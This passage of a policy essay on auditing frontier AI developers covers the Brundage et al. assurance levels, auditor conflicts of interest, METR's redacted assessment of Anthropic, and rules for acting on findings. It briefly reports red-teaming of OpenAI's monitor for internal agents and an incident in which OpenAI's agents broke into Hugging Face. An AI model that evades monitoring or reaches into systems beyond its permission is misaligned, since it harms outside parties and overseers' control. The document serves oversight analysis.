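Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, proposed a system in January that would use many of these checks. Their auditors would verify companies' claims about safety and security, and compare their practices with their own policies, the law and good practice in the industry. The audits would cover the whole organisation, including how it uses AI internally, protects its information and makes safety decisions. Auditors could examine governance records, the allocation of computing power and the inner workings of models, and they could interview staff. How much they saw would depend on the level of assurance they were trying to provide:

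| Level | What it would involve | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The best of current practice, with heavy reliance on information from the company | Yes. The proposal recommends it for frontier developers generally |
| 2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader view of its risks | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| 3 | Fewer assumptions taken on trust than at level 2 | Not yet |
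| 4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet |

The levels would help readers interpret a clean report. At level 1, a clean report might mean only that the auditors found no fault in what the company showed them. Auditors cannot yet rule out deception by a determined AI company, so a government that wanted this assurance would have to fund research into how to provide it.

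Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to state the conditions under which it remains valid. For example, auditors might examine safety culture periodically and review launch decisions again after a serious incident. An assessment of company E's safety team would lose much of its value if half the team left the following month.

The proposal has 48 authors, some of whom work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that could gain work or influence from it. They argue that other industries already let auditors see confidential material under strict terms. This is a good answer to the claim that AI companies have too many secrets to be audited. However, the proposal's two highest levels depend on methods that do not yet exist.

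### Who pays the auditor

An auditor who depends on a company's fees has a reason to be lenient, because the company can hire someone else next year. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial relationships and people to wait before moving between auditing and the industry. They would also standardise audit contracts so that companies could not shop for a favourable auditor. They want a body that audits the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation, and they call for urgent work on other ways to pay for audits. One possibility is for companies to pay into a common fund from which an independent body hires the auditor.

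METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest by relying mainly on donations. It accepts no funding from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier developers, but it uses large amounts of free computing from the companies. Anthropic (2026) agrees in *An update on independent evaluators* that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate.

An evaluator can depend on a company without taking its money. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff, that its people are socially too close to Anthropic's, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. During the Anthropic assessment, one team member received and declined a job offer from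 the company. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work.

Gyges is right that METR cannot force Anthropic to do anything. But METR has voiced criticisms despite its dependence. An evaluator without power can still be useful if it publishes unwelcome findings, though it may have had to negotiate for the right to publish them.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

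The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They studied internal data on benchmarks, training, headcount and AI use. Anthropic could decline individual requests, but according to Brinsa the access was better than METR had expected. METR did not ask to try the company's unreleased models itself.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain about this figure and would not have been surprised if the rate were 1.3 or three times the earlier one. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

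METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of forecasts and research bottlenecks. METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on the missing evidence, so readers know how much they are taking on trust. They can see that the benchmark estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times under different assumptions, but they have much less evidence for judging whether AI caused most of the speed-up.

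Midway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion on it. Bot Mutiny does not explain why. The check could have produced the kind of figure that would have settled the argument over OpenAI's 20% computing pledge.

METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, but it added that the speed-up might plausibly have exceeded two. Brinsa reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and thought "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public wording was consistent with the central estimate but expressed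 more certainty than the private version that the speed-up was below two.

The difference matters because Anthropic's framework has a threshold for compressing two years of progress into one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Outsiders with only the public report could not have known that the company was less sure in private.

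British MPs have since tried to see the missing evidence, but on 4 December Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to give a House of Commons committee the unredacted assessment. In the letter, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) wrote that the omitted details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, but accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day in a letter with the same title and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December (Byrne, 2026). White's reasons are good ones for not publishing the details, but weaker ones for withholding them from a committee that would keep them secret.

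### Other assessments in 2026

Two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks inside OpenAI looking for weaknesses in the system that monitors its internal AI agents. They found vulnerabilities in the version used up to 21 July. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny. A follow-up visit would show whether the fixes worked. The exercise is a good example of testing a safeguard directly instead of relying on a description of it.

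METR also investigated the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Cotra notes that the published report explained METR's methods but left out its code and the instructions it gave to the AI models it used. She argues that evaluators should publish enough evidence for other scientists to form their own views, partly because this would expose evaluators who are too friendly to a company.

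In October, Anthropic announced that it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment and workspace, but that Anthropic can still require some redactions. Like ethnographers, evaluators who stay for months might notice habits that a visitor would miss.

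### Making a company act on a finding

A qualitative finding can influence a release only if it arrives in time and someone is obliged to respond to it. METR published its review of Anthropic's February risk report in May, and its review of the August report in November. When the first review came out, METR expected Anthropic to update the public version of its report, but the company had already been using the models for months.

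The mildest useful rule would require a named executive to respond to the finding in writing within perhaps ten working days. The response would accept or reject the finding, give reasons and set a date for any repair. The manager at company E who cut the tester's recommendation would have had to explain the cut to someone more senior. If the fault later hurt a customer, investigators would know who had seen the warning and why that person had dismissed it.

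Written answers take little effort, but executives can learn to write empty ones. The assessor should therefore be able to send an inadequate answer to the board, and the company could publish how many findings remain unresolved. Under California's Senate Bill 53, a company that promised in its published safety framework to answer every serious finding within ten days could be breaking the law if it failed to do so. Stelling and colleagues point out that what counts as a violation is still legally unclear, but a missed deadline would be fairly easy to prove.

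A stronger rule would block a release until the company had resolved the finding. OpenAI made a similar promise after the sycophantic GPT-4o update, saying that qualitative evidence could stop a launch. The total delay for each real fault caught depends on how often the assessors are wrong. If each block delayed a release by two weeks and one block in five concerned a real fault, the company would lose ten weeks for every real fault it caught. That might be too long for an irritating change in a chatbot's tone, but it would be justified if the fault let novices get help with a biological weapon.

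The company could match the consequence to the strength of the evidence and the severity of the possible harm:

| Evidence | Consequence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| One person's account, without support | The assessor looks for a second source | A few more interviews |
| Two independent sources | An executive must answer in writing | Several days of staff time |
| Two independent sources and documents from the time, about a possible severe harm | The release waits until someone outside the product team confirms that the company has resolved the problem | Delay, sometimes because of a false alarm |

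The last rule needs a time limit for reviewing the evidence. Otherwise one stubborn assessor could hold up a product indefinitely, and executives would soon abolish the rule. A second assessor could review the finding within a week, and the board could overrule both assessors if it recorded its reasons. If the company had only one account of an imminent catastrophe, it should pause while it looked for a second source.

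Giving qualitative findings more influence over release decisions can make the evidence worse. Engineers may speak less freely if an interview could delay their colleagues' launch, and a manager who expects a release to be blocked has more reason to keep doubts out of emails. Airlines reduced a similar problem by promising that nobody would be disciplined for what an observer saw. An AI company could likewise block a release without punishing the people whose mistakes made this necessary, unless they had deliberately hidden evidence.

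Outsiders can impose consequences too. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits when they buy AI systems, especially for health and defence. A hospital could refuse to renew a contract until the developer had responded to the auditor's findings. This would put little pressure on a company with few such customers, and a hospital that already depended on the system might hesitate to let the contract lapse.
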